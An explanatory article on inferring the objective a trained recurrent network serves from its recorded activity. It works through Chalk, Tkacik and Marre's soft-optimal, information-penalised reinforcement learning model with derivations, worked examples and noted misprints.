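# Inferring the function of a trained recurrent neural network from its behaviour

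## What it means to infer a trained network's function

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does some task well, but it does not reveal how or why the network works. One way to describe the network is by its function, meaning an objective that its behaviour seems to serve. Inferring this function from behaviour means working out the objective from what the network does, without reading the weights.

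Neuroscientists have faced this problem for longer than computer scientists have. A patch of retina is also a network of connected units. Evolution and experience trained it, and no record exists of the objective. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, proposed a general way to infer the objective from neural recordings. The training objective of an artificial network is usually on record, but Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, point out that the companies behind many leading systems release neither the weights nor the training data. Outsiders then have little besides behaviour to study.

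### A network of eight units

A recurrent network has a state that depends on its previous state as well as on its input, which gives it a memory. Chalk and colleagues built a small one, with eight units, to test their ideas. Each unit is either silent (−1) or firing a spike (+1). A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a nerve cell sends. The eight values form the network's state σ, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible states. The input x is a single number, −1 or +1, that flips with probability 0.02 at each time step. In each update, one randomly chosen unit takes a new value with a probability $\pi_i(\sigma_i \mid \sigma, x)$ that depends on the input and on the other units, while the other seven stay the same.

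Those response probabilities and the statistics of the input together determine everything the network does, and an observer with enough recordings could estimate them all. The network's function would still not be obvious. Chalk and colleagues had optimised the network to keep exactly two units firing under one input and six under the other, and they remark that this is hard to guess from the activity. (Their main text pairs two spikes with x = −1, but their methods section pairs them with x = +1.) Twenty-eight different states have two units firing, and another 28 have six. The network moves among these states, and to get from two to six it has to pass through three, four and five, which it was not optimised to produce.

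### Three things "function" can mean

A trained network's "function" can mean its input-output map, the objective that the map serves, or the algorithm, which is the series of steps that leads from input to output. The input-output map is the rule that assigns an output, or a probability for each possible output, to every input and state.

A thermostat illustrates the difference between a map, an objective and an algorithm. Suppose it switches the boiler on when the room cools to 19 °C, switches it off when the room reaches 21 °C, and leaves it as it was in between. This rule is the map, and it makes the thermostat a recurrent device with one bit of memory. The objective is to keep the room near 20 °C. The algorithm, in a digital thermostat, is to read a sensor, compare the reading with two stored thresholds, and change the stored bit if the temperature has crossed one of them.

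A tenant can know a thermostat's objective and nothing else about it. A guest with a thermometer could work out its whole input-output map without learning how it works or whether it is there to keep people comfortable or to protect a piano. An engineer with the circuit diagram knows the steps it carries out, but not its purpose or the thresholds the owner will choose. Dennett (1981) takes the point about purpose further in *True Believers*, observing that the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone attached it to other inputs and outputs.

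A trained network's map, algorithm and objective are also distinct, and knowing one does not always reveal the others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps round as on a clock face. The experimenters had chosen the map and the objective, so both were known. The algorithm used Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. The same review mentions image classifiers that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The designers' objective was to name the fish, and the map agreed with it well enough on the training photographs, but a picture of an empty hand would presumably show the difference. So even a fully recorded training objective does not settle which objective the finished network's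 behaviour serves.

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the vision scientist David Marr. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) argued that the nervous system must be understood at several "nearly independent" levels of description. That paper has four levels, and his later work has three. In the later scheme, the computational level describes the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level describes the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, and the implementation level describes their physical form. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* explains that the computational level covers both what the system computes and why that computation suits the task. Marr's example is a cash register, which computes addition because addition has the properties shoppers expect of a bill, such as a total that doesn't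 depend on the order of the items. The "what" corresponds to the input-output map, and the "why" corresponds roughly to the objective.

The independence is not complete, because an objective does leave traces in the map. Language models train mainly on predicting the next word or word fragment, which favours common text over rare text. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. Someone who thought of the system purely as a counter would have had no reason to expect this difference.

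*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the effort to understand trained networks by identifying the features, circuits and learned algorithms inside them that give rise to their behaviour. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe its goal as a succinct algorithm that explains a model's decisions on a task, and add that the field still lacks a precise notion of a valid interpretation.

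### Guessing the objective or solving for it

Neuroscientists have mostly reasoned from objective to behaviour. Młynarski (2025), in *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations*, sets out the steps of this top-down, or normative, approach. The theorist postulates an objective for, say, a cell in the retina, decides which of the cell's parameters θ bear on it, works out the values that would serve it best, and then compares them with the real cell. In symbols,

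$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \,\langle U(\theta) - \lambda C(\theta)\rangle$$

where U scores performance on the objective, C is a cost such as energy, λ sets how heavily the cost weighs, and the angle brackets average over stimuli and responses. A close match between θ* and the real parameters counts as evidence for the postulated objective.

The approach has had successes. According to one theory, the retina's output cells save capacity by signalling only how the brightness at one spot differs from the brightness around it. When noise is much stronger than the signal, the best design averages over a wide, shallow surround. Młynarski describes a recording from thousands of these cells that matches this prediction. Cells receiving input from the dim lower part of the visual field had diffuse surrounds, while cells serving the upper part had sharp ones.

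Chalk and colleagues still have two objections to the top-down approach. It requires a correct guess about the circuit's function in advance, and for many circuits nobody has one. Even a correct guess can look wrong, because a circuit may have several good ways of doing the same job and the theorist may have derived a different one from the one the animal uses. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, show that this second problem arises even in a model neuron with just two parameters, the position and slope of its response curve. The neuron's objective is to convey which of three situations (predator, prey or mate) produced a stimulus. Four settings are equally good, because the curve can rise or fall, as steeply as possible, at either of two positions. These settings are surrounded by broad ridges where a sizeable change in the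 parameters reduces performance only slightly. If a real neuron's parameters lay on a ridge, it would be hard to say whether they supported the theory.

The inverse approach infers a circuit's objective from recordings. *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* describes an extreme version, which would find the target functions, constraints and learning rules that together produce every measured feature of a circuit, and acknowledges that this is hard to do. The approach is attractive because knowing the objective could help predict how neurons respond in new settings, where a model that only describes their responses in one setting often fails. Chalk and colleagues hypothesise that the objective stays the same when cells die or the stimuli change, so it can be used to calculate how the circuit will adapt.

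The inverse approach still involves guesswork, because it replaces a guess about the objective with an assumption about how objectives produce behaviour. For example, researchers might assume that the network does the best it can, subject to certain limits and errors. This assumption is the optimality model, and every inferred objective depends on it.

### Rewards, policies and information

To solve for an objective one has to write it as something a calculation can return. The usual framework is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that the earlier past makes no further difference:

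$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

For a heated room, the state s might be the temperature of the air and of the radiators, and the action a is to run the boiler or not. The reward function gives each state a number for how desirable it is. With the air at temperature T, a sensible choice is

$$r(s) = -(T - 20)^2$$

which is highest at 20 °C and falls off on either side. The policy π(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state. Take an unreliable thermostat with

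$$\pi(\text{on} \mid \text{below } 20) = 0.9, \qquad \pi(\text{on} \mid \text{above } 20) = 0.1$$

The value function adds up what lies ahead. It is the reward, less any cost c, expected from a state onward:

$$v(s) = r(s) - c(s) - L + \sum_{s'} p_\pi(s' \mid s)\, v(s')$$

Here s′ is the next state, $p_\pi(s' \mid s)$ is its probability under the policy, and L is the long-run average of reward minus cost. Subtracting L at every step keeps the sum finite. Value and reward can differ a lot. A room at 17 °C has the same reward whether its radiators are hot or cold, but its value is higher when they are hot, because the room is about to warm up.

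Three quantities from information theory measure how closely actions follow states. Entropy is the uncertainty of a random choice, in bits:

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a)$$

If the room is below 20 °C half the time and above it the other half, the unreliable thermostat runs the boiler half the time overall, and the entropy of its action is 1 bit. For an observer who knows which side of 20 °C the room is on, only 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. Mutual information is the difference, the amount that the state tells about the action:

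$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

which comes to 0.53 bits. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution p departs from another, q:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log_2 \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

If p is the thermostat's policy in a cold room and q is its overall distribution of actions, the divergence is again 0.53 bits. This matches the mutual information, which is the average of that divergence over all states. Both quantities would be zero for a thermostat whose actions didn't depend on the room. The 2021 method uses the mutual information as a penalty, on the assumption that a unit's output can depend only so much on its inputs.

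Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding a good policy for a given reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, either to let a machine learn a skill from an expert or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They first characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. There are always many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, their method therefore picks, from the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, one that also scores well on other properties, such as separating good policies clearly from bad ones.

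### When attributing an objective is justified

As the zero reward suggests, a functional attribution, meaning a claim that a network's behaviour serves a stated objective, might be empty if some reward function will fit any behaviour. Much recent work on AI systems takes its answer to this problem from Dennett, who distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance is to assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. On Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity from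 the intentional stance.

Dennett himself raised the obvious objection that the lectern in a lecture hall behaves exactly like an agent that wants to stay where it is. He replied that attributing this desire to the lectern gives people no new predictive power, because they already knew it would stay put and tailored the desire to fit. To be useful, an attribution has to improve predictions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a hibernating bear. The bear acts as if it believed that cold makes food scarce, and people can use that description to anticipate what bears may do as the climate warms.

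The objection that attributing a function or goal depends on the observer is harder to dismiss. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat doesn't need to attribute goals to it, and a sufficiently clever physicist wouldn't need to attribute them to us. Dennett answered that such a physicist would still miss something real. Indefinitely many different finger movements would place the same order for 500 shares, and someone who tracked only the movements would never see what they have in common. Similarly, someone who has all of a network's weights can compute every output and still not notice that a second network with quite different weights does the same job. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's criterion into a matter of degree by treating a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it optimises some goal predicts what it does.

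An objective can predict a system's behaviour without being the only one that does. A simple thermostat, for example, could control a boiler or a water tank equally well. Dennett imagined giving the thermostat a way to see shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the job of choosing and buying the fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to find anything else the thermostat could be controlling, until only one interpretation is left, "practically (but never in principle)".

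## Describing the network as an optimiser under constraints

Chalk and colleagues took their optimality model from reinforcement learning, where a textbook problem is an agent finding its way through a maze. To apply this theory to a network, they had to decide what counts as the agent, what its actions are, and what stops it from acting perfectly.

### Each unit as an agent

In their 2020 preprint, *Training and inferring neural network function with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre called each neuron an "agent", meaning only that it acts according to a policy. The network corresponds to the maze as follows.

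| | Agent in a maze | Unit in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Action | move up, down, left or right | fire or stay silent |
| State | position in the maze | activity of all the units, plus the input |
| Environment | the walls | the other units and the input |
| Policy | probability of each move at each position | response probability $\pi_i$ |

The theorist uses the reward r(σ, x) to rank network states σ by how well they serve the function for a given input x. The units don't receive this reward as a signal. If the function is to represent the input, for example, a suitable reward is $-(x - \hat{x}(\sigma))^2$, where $\hat{x}(\sigma)$ is an estimate of the input computed from the network's state alone.

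"Behaviour" in this method therefore means the activity of every unit. The method can be used without reading the weights, but it needs the activity of the hidden units, so the outputs of an artificial network alone are not enough.

The more familiar choice is to treat the whole network as one agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) does this for any machine with inputs, an internal state, and outputs that depend on that state. It interprets each internal state as a belief about an outside world and each output as an action. The interpretation is acceptable if the beliefs change as probability theory requires when inputs arrive, and if the actions are the best ones for some goal given those beliefs. This goal concerns the outside world, whereas the reward in Chalk and colleagues' model depends on the state of the network and its input. Their model also assumes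 that the input follows its own statistics, p(x′|x), regardless of what the units do, so it suits a piece of retina shown a film better than a network that steers a robot.

Kostas, Nota and Thomas (2019) connect the two views in *Asynchronous Coagent Networks*. They studied networks in which every unit is a separate learner that treats the other units and the outside world as its environment. They proved that if each unit adjusts its own parameters in the direction that improves the shared reward, the whole network also moves, on average, in the direction that improves that reward. The result covers recurrent networks and units that update at different rates.

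But a network can stop improving before it reaches the best policy. Suppose two units earn a reward of 2 when both fire, 1 when both are silent and 0 otherwise. If both always stay silent, one unit firing alone would lower the reward to 0, although both firing together would raise it to 2. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a similar example and calls such a policy "agent-by-agent optimal". *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that an overall optimum is always agent-by-agent optimal, but the converse doesn't always hold. Chalk and colleagues optimise one unit at a time, so their procedure could stop at a policy that isn't the best overall. The inferred reward would then be one that no unit can increase by changing its behaviour alone, which is a weaker claim than that the network maximises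 it.

One could also doubt that a unit is an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Discovering Agents* that modellers often assume who the agent is without much justification. They propose testing whether the supposed agent would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An existing thermostat fails this test because it would behave the same way if someone converted the heater into a cooler. The thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. By the same test, a unit with fixed response probabilities is not an agent, but the unit together with the evolution or learning that shaped it may be. This matters for Chalk and colleagues' predictions about cell death and new stimuli, which hold only if something readjusts the responses.

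### The coding cost

With no limits, the best policy would simply take the best action in every state. Chalk and colleagues prevent this by penalising the mutual information between action and state. For a single agent the objective is

$$L = \langle r(s)\rangle - \lambda\, I(a;s)$$

where the angle brackets average over the states the agent visits. The constant λ is a price, the amount of reward that one unit of information has to earn to be worth using. Logarithms from here on are natural ones, so information comes in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

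The same penalty can be charged state by state. The coding cost of a state is the divergence between the policy there and the agent's average distribution of actions, p(a):

$$c(s) = D_{KL}\big(\pi(a \mid s)\,\|\,p(a)\big), \qquad L = \langle r(s) - \lambda\, c(s)\rangle$$

An agent that acts in the same way everywhere pays nothing. For a network of n units, Chalk and colleagues add up the information terms:

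$$L = \langle r(\sigma, x)\rangle - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\tilde{\sigma}_i;\, \sigma, x)$$

Here $\tilde{\sigma}_i$ is unit i's proposed update, the value it will take if its turn comes.

Summing the penalty over units counts repeated information more than once. If eight units all copied an input that carries one bit, the total penalty would be for eight bits. If a single agent controlled all eight units, the penalty would be for one bit, because their joint action reveals only one bit about the state.

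### Deriving the best policy

The derivation starts from the value function v(s), with λc(s) as the cost. Hold v and p(a) fixed and look for the best policy in one state s. Write Q(s, a) for the expected next value after action a:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, v(s')$$

The value function also contains r(s) and the constant L, but these are the same whatever the agent does next, so they drop out. What remains to maximise is the expected next value minus the coding cost:

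$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[\,Q(s,a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a)}\right]$$

The probabilities must add up to one, which calls for a Lagrange multiplier γ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(a)} - \lambda + \gamma = 0$$

Neither λ nor γ varies with the action, so after rearranging they only affect the normalisation, and the solution is

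$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} p(b)\, e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}}$$

The probability of an action is thus proportional to how often the agent takes it overall, multiplied by a term that grows exponentially with the value the action leads to. This is a soft-optimal policy, which favours better actions but does not always choose them. Its sharpness is β = 1/λ.

The formula does not give the policy directly, because v and p(a) depend on the policy. Chalk and colleagues therefore alternate between recomputing the value function and the policy until neither changes. No round can lower L. The new policy does at least as well as the old one when the cost is measured against the old average frequencies. Switching to the new policy's own average then cannot raise the cost, because a policy's own average is the reference that minimises the average divergence, as Leibfried and Grau-Moya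 (2019) show in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya also warn that the average depends on the policy in all states at once, so the standard proofs of convergence to a unique optimum don't carry over directly. The procedure can also get stuck if a unit never fires. The unit's average firing frequency is then zero, and because the formula multiplies by that average at every step, the unit never starts firing, however valuable firing might be.

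### From one agent to n units

Because the network updates one randomly chosen unit at a time, unit i's proposal takes effect with probability 1/n. Otherwise some other unit changes, and the proposal makes no difference. Its expected next value is therefore

$$Q_i(\tilde{\sigma}_i) = \frac{1}{n}\, V_i(\tilde{\sigma}_i) + \text{constant}, \qquad V_i(\tilde{\sigma}_i) = \sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x)\, v(\sigma_{/i}, \tilde{\sigma}_i, x')$$

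where $\sigma_{/i}$ is the state of all the other units. The constant cancels in the normalisation, which leaves

$$\pi_i(\tilde{\sigma}_i \mid \sigma, x) \propto p(\tilde{\sigma}_i)\, e^{V_i(\tilde{\sigma}_i)/(n\lambda)}$$

The only change is that nλ replaces λ. The coding penalty applies to a unit at every step, but the unit influences the network at only one step in n, so its information is effectively penalised n times as heavily.

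A binary unit has just two options. Let $p_i$ be its average firing probability and $\Delta_i = V_i(+1) - V_i(-1)$ the advantage of firing over staying silent. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds of firing:

$$\frac{\pi_i(+1)}{\pi_i(-1)} = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\, e^{\Delta_i/(n\lambda)}$$

and therefore

$$\pi_i(+1) = \left(1 + \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\, e^{-\Delta_i/(n\lambda)}\right)^{-1}$$

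The published paper prints this equation with $p_i/(1-p_i)$ and a positive exponent inside the bracket. As printed, it gives the probability of staying silent. This appears to be a misprint, since it contradicts the general formula the equation is derived from.

In the eight-unit network, λ was 0.114, so nλ is about 0.91. A unit that fires half the time overall fires with probability 0.75 when firing has an advantage of 1, and 0.96 when the advantage is 3. A unit that fires a quarter of the time overall needs an advantage of about 1 to fire with probability 0.5.

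Chalk and colleagues adjusted the coding cost in that simulation by measuring it for each unit against the average firing rate of the whole population. Otherwise, a unit that never changes would have no coding cost, so two units could always fire and two never fire, while the other four followed the input, giving a total of exactly two or six spikes. With the average rate at about one half, a unit that always fires has a coding cost of log 2, or 0.69 nats, at every step.

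### What λ does

The effect of λ is clearer in the maze, a 15 by 15 grid with barriers and a reward at the bottom right. An agent that reached the reward returned immediately to a starting point at the top left. Each move had a 5% chance of being random, whatever the agent had selected. Chalk and colleagues found the best policy for λ = 0.013 and for λ = 0.13.

Suppose two moves are equally common overall, but one leads to a value 0.1 higher. The agent prefers the higher-value move by about 2,200 to 1 at λ = 0.013, but by only 2.2 to 1 at λ = 0.13.

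A rough calculation shows how severely the higher information penalty restricts the agent. If the reward is worth 1 and the start and goal are in opposite corners, a trip takes at least 28 moves, so the agent earns at most about 0.036 per move. An agent that ignores its position incurs no penalty, so using information is pointless if the penalty exceeds 0.036 per move. At λ = 0.13, this limit allows about 0.4 bits per move, less than the 1 bit needed to choose freely between right and down. At λ = 0.013, it allows 4 bits, more than the 2 bits needed to specify one of four directions. The agent with the higher penalty accordingly follows simpler trajectories and collects less reward.

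A heavy penalty on information makes behaviour habitual rather than random. As λ grows, the exponential flattens and the policy approaches p(a), the agent's usual mix of actions. An agent that has to get from top left to bottom right presumably favours moving right and down, even where a barrier makes that a poor choice. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, note that when all actions are equally common overall, the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax, which has no p(a) term.

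People seem to behave this way too. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024), 200 people learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. Their choices shifted towards the keys they pressed most often overall, and time pressure strengthened this shift. The result supports the formula as a description of people's one-step choices, but it provides little evidence about single neurons.

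The habit term depends on the exact form of the penalty. Chalk and colleagues cite *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (Tiomkin and Tishby, 2017) for the constraint, but that paper penalises a related quantity, directed information, and its solution has a uniform reference distribution. That penalty pushes an agent towards using all its actions equally. Two researchers who both say they "penalise information" could therefore infer different rewards from the same recording.

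### What the model assumes

Chalk and colleagues assume Markov dynamics, which real neurons violate because a cell that has just fired is unlikely to fire again for a short while. The remedy is to include several recent time steps in the state, but the number of states then grows quickly. For eight units, it rises from 256 to almost 17 million when the state covers three time steps.

The model includes only one cost, the coding cost, but real neurons also use energy for every spike and have to fit their wiring into limited space. Chalk and colleagues suggest that a cost left out of the model can show up in the inferred reward, making states with a lot of firing look less desirable. The predictions might still hold, but the inferred reward would then reflect some of the network's costs as well as its function.

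This approach assumes that all units serve one shared reward, but networks can work without one. In *What should a neuron aim for?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits by giving each hidden unit its own goal, which was to pass on information on which the image and the correct label agree and which neighbouring units don't already carry. The network was about as accurate as one trained in the usual way on a single global objective. A single reward function inferred for such a network might summarise what the units achieve together, but none of them would have been optimising it.

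Finally, each unit's policy is optimal given full knowledge of how the rest of the network behaves, because the value function depends on every other unit's responses and on the statistics of the input. *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* (Moore, Genkin and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its model neuron also acts on its surroundings, including feedback loops through the body and the outside world, but has to learn from experience how they respond. In one simulation, the neuron learned to hold a simple system steady but failed to adapt when the researchers changed how the system worked, and a small jolt then produced large and often unstable swings. Adding a little random noise to the neuron's output fixed the problem, because the noise kept revealing how the system responded. In Chalk and colleagues' model, a unit is noisy because the model penalises precision. Irregular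 firing could come from either source, and an observer who assumes the wrong one will misjudge the value of the states the network reaches.

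## Recovering the objective from recorded activity

The soft-optimal formula turns a reward into response probabilities. Chalk and colleagues invert it to infer the reward that would have produced the response probabilities in a recording. For a network with no external input, this gives a formula for the reward that is short enough to evaluate by hand, but with an input, finding the reward takes a numerical search.

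### A formula for networks without input

When there is no input, the value of a unit's choice depends only on the network state it leads to. Unit i's soft-optimal policy is then

$$\pi_i(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i}) = \frac{p(\sigma_i)\, e^{v(\sigma)/(n\lambda)}}{Z_i(\sigma_{/i})}$$

where $Z_i$ is the sum of the numerator over the unit's two options, firing and silence.

Statisticians call this way of updating one unit at a time Gibbs sampling, and they know how often it visits each state in the long run:

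$$p(\sigma) \propto e^{v(\sigma)/(n\lambda)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\sigma_i)$$

To check this, hold every unit except i fixed. Only $p(\sigma_i)$ and the exponential can still vary, and normalising their product gives the policy above. Taking logarithms then turns frequencies into values:

$$v(\sigma) = n\lambda \log \frac{p(\sigma)}{\prod_i p(\sigma_i)} + \text{constant}$$

The denominator is how often the state would occur if the units fired independently at their usual rates. A state has a high value if it occurs more often than that.

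A state's value includes whatever tends to follow it, so the next step is to separate out the reward. The equation that defines the value function, the Bellman equation, can be rearranged as

$$r(\sigma) = v(\sigma) + \lambda c(\sigma) + L - \sum_{\sigma'} p(\sigma' \mid \sigma)\, v(\sigma')$$

The coding cost c(σ) is an average of $\log[\pi_i/p(\sigma_i)]$, added up over the units. Substituting the soft-optimal policy into it gives

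$$\lambda c(\sigma) = \sum_{\sigma'} p(\sigma' \mid \sigma)\, v(\sigma') - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log Z_i(\sigma_{/i})$$

The expected next value therefore cancels, leaving

$$r(\sigma) = v(\sigma) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log Z_i(\sigma_{/i}) + L$$

The policy formula also gives $\log Z_i = v(\sigma)/(n\lambda) - \log[p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})/p(\sigma_i)]$, where $p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})$ is another way of writing $\pi_i$. Adding up n of these terms and multiplying by λ produces exactly one v(σ), which cancels as well. The result is

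$$r(\sigma) = \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})}{p(\sigma_i)} + L$$

The published paper has nλ instead of λ at the front of this formula, in both the main text and the methods section. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's intermediate equations lead to λ. The factor n belongs in the value function but disappears when the n terms are added.

Each term in the sum compares the probability of a unit's current value given the other units' values with the overall probability of that value. A state has a high reward if the units' values make one another unusually likely. A common state does not necessarily have a high reward. For example, eight independent units that each fire 5% of the time would all be silent about two-thirds of the time, but every term would be log 1 = 0, so silence would have the same reward as every other state.

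The formula requires only the frequency of each state, not the order of the states. It also gives a reward whenever every state occurs, even if the network was not optimising anything.

### Two units, worked by hand

Suppose two units each fire half the time, and they agree (both firing or both silent) 80% of the time. Given one unit's value, the other matches it with probability 0.8. Each unit therefore contributes log(0.8/0.5) to the sum when the two agree and log(0.2/0.5) when they disagree. The difference in reward is

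$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{disagree}} = 2\lambda\left(\log\frac{0.8}{0.5} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.5}\right) = 2\lambda \log 4 \approx 2.77\lambda$$

It is possible to check this without the formula, by maximising the objective directly. Let R be the extra reward for agreeing, and suppose that each unit, when its turn comes, matches the other with probability q. The units then agree a fraction q of the time. With both firing rates held at one half, the objective is

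$$L(q) = Rq - 2\lambda\left[\log 2 + q\log q + (1-q)\log(1-q)\right]$$

where the square bracket is the information each unit's response carries about the other unit. The maximum is where the slope is zero:

$$R = 2\lambda \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Setting q = 0.8 gives R = 2λ log 4, as before. The printed formula would give twice as much, 5.55λ. But with a reward that large, the best value of q would be 16/17, so the units would agree 94% of the time instead of 80%.

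The error is easy to overlook because the overall scale of the reward often doesn't matter. λ cannot be inferred from a recording, so Chalk and colleagues set it to 1, which is harmless because multiplying the reward and the coding cost by the same number doesn't change the best behaviour. But the extra n multiplies only the reward. For an eight-unit network, the printed formula would weight reward eight times too heavily relative to information, so the predicted network would be too precise. The paper's own simulations should be unaffected, since they use other methods to infer rewards.

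The check also depends on holding the firing rates at one half. If the rates could change, both units could fire all the time and would always agree, at no coding cost. With R = 2.77λ, this would score 2.77λ, while agreeing 80% of the time scores only 1.83λ. So the inferred reward makes the recorded behaviour consistent with the soft-optimal formula, but some other behaviour might still score higher.

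### Networks with an input

When the network receives an input, a unit's best response depends on the average value over the inputs that might come next, and the value function no longer has a closed-form solution. Chalk and colleagues instead use maximum likelihood, searching for the values that make the recording most probable.

1. Estimate the input statistics p(x′|x) and each unit's average firing probability from the recording.
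2. Choose a trial value v(σ, x) for every combination of network state and input.
3. Use the soft-optimal formula to calculate how each unit would respond if those values were correct.
4. Calculate how probable the recorded sequence of states would be under those responses, and adjust the values to make it more probable. Repeat until there is no further improvement.
5. Convert the final values into rewards with the Bellman equation.

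The score in step 4 is the average, over all recorded time steps, of

$$\log p(\sigma' \mid \sigma, x) = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(\sigma'_i \mid \sigma, x)\,\delta(\sigma'_{/i}, \sigma_{/i})$$

where δ is 1 if all the units other than i stayed the same and 0 otherwise. If one unit changed, only that unit's term survives. If nothing changed, any of the units could have been the one updated, so all n terms count.

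The last step uses

$$r(\sigma, x) = v(\sigma, x) - \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{\sigma_i} p(\sigma_i)\, e^{\langle v(\sigma, x')\rangle/(n\lambda)} + L$$

where the angle brackets average over the next input x′. This is the same equation as before, with the normalising sum written out.

The coding cost also makes it possible to rule out the all-zero reward, which fitted every policy in Ng and Russell's method. If the reward were zero, the coding cost would lead each unit to ignore the input and the other units. A recording in which units respond to them is therefore inconsistent with a zero reward.

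### Larger networks

The number of states doubles with every added unit. Twenty units have about a million states, and 100 have about 10³⁰, far too many to observe even once each. For larger networks, Chalk and colleagues therefore replace the table of values with an equation that has fewer parameters. One choice is a quadratic function:

$$v(\sigma) = \sum_{i,\, j\neq i} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j + \sum_i h_i\,\sigma_i$$

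Here $J_{ij}$ measures how valuable it is for units i and j to agree, and $h_i$ measures how valuable it is for unit i to fire. With one number per pair and one per unit, 100 units require 5,050 parameters.

Substituting this function into the steady-state formula gives a pairwise Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

$$p(\sigma) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i,\, j\neq i} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j + \sum_i h_i\,\sigma_i\Big)$$

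The J and h in this formula absorb the factor 1/(nλ) and the units' average firing probabilities. Neuroscientists already fit Ising models to recordings to describe which cells tend to fire together. If the optimality model is right, the fitted couplings also describe which combinations are valuable to the network.

However, the values no longer determine the reward. A network limited to pairwise couplings may be unable to adopt the best policy for its reward, and different rewards can lead to the same policy. A network of 12 units, for instance, has 78 parameters but 4,096 states that could each have a different reward. The analyst has to make a further assumption, such as that only a few states are rewarded or that the reward depends only on how many units fire. Chalk and colleagues tried several such assumptions on a simulated ring of 12 units, and some led to better predictions than others.

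### Recovering a spike-count rule

The eight-unit network was the first test of the likelihood method. Its true reward was 1 for the right number of spikes and 0 otherwise. In the inference, each of the 512 combinations of state and input (256 states, two inputs) could have any reward.

The inferred rewards fell into two groups, which the researchers separated with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar numbers. The higher group contained the 56 combinations with exactly two spikes under one input and exactly six under the other. Before plotting the inferred rewards, the researchers rescaled them to have the same mean and variance as the true ones. The plot therefore shows that the method recovered the pattern of rewards, but not their size relative to the coding cost.

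Chalk and colleagues then varied the length of the recording, counting each time step as one sample and averaging over 20 simulations. With few samples, the inferred rewards were spread out and matched the true ones poorly, but as the number of samples grew, they clustered more tightly around 0 and 1. Rewards for rarely visited states are presumably the hardest to infer, because a network that nearly always has two or six units firing gives little information about what happens when all eight fire.

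The method outputs a list of 512 numbers, and someone still has to recognise the rule they follow. That was fairly easy here because the reward had just two levels and depended only on the input and the spike count. If the rewarded states had been 56 arbitrary patterns, the list would have been just as accurate but much harder to put into words.

### Finding out what a network encodes

The second test concerned efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory neurons transmit as much information as they can within their limits. It does not specify which features of a stimulus are worth transmitting. Chalk and colleagues asked whether the inferred reward could identify those features.

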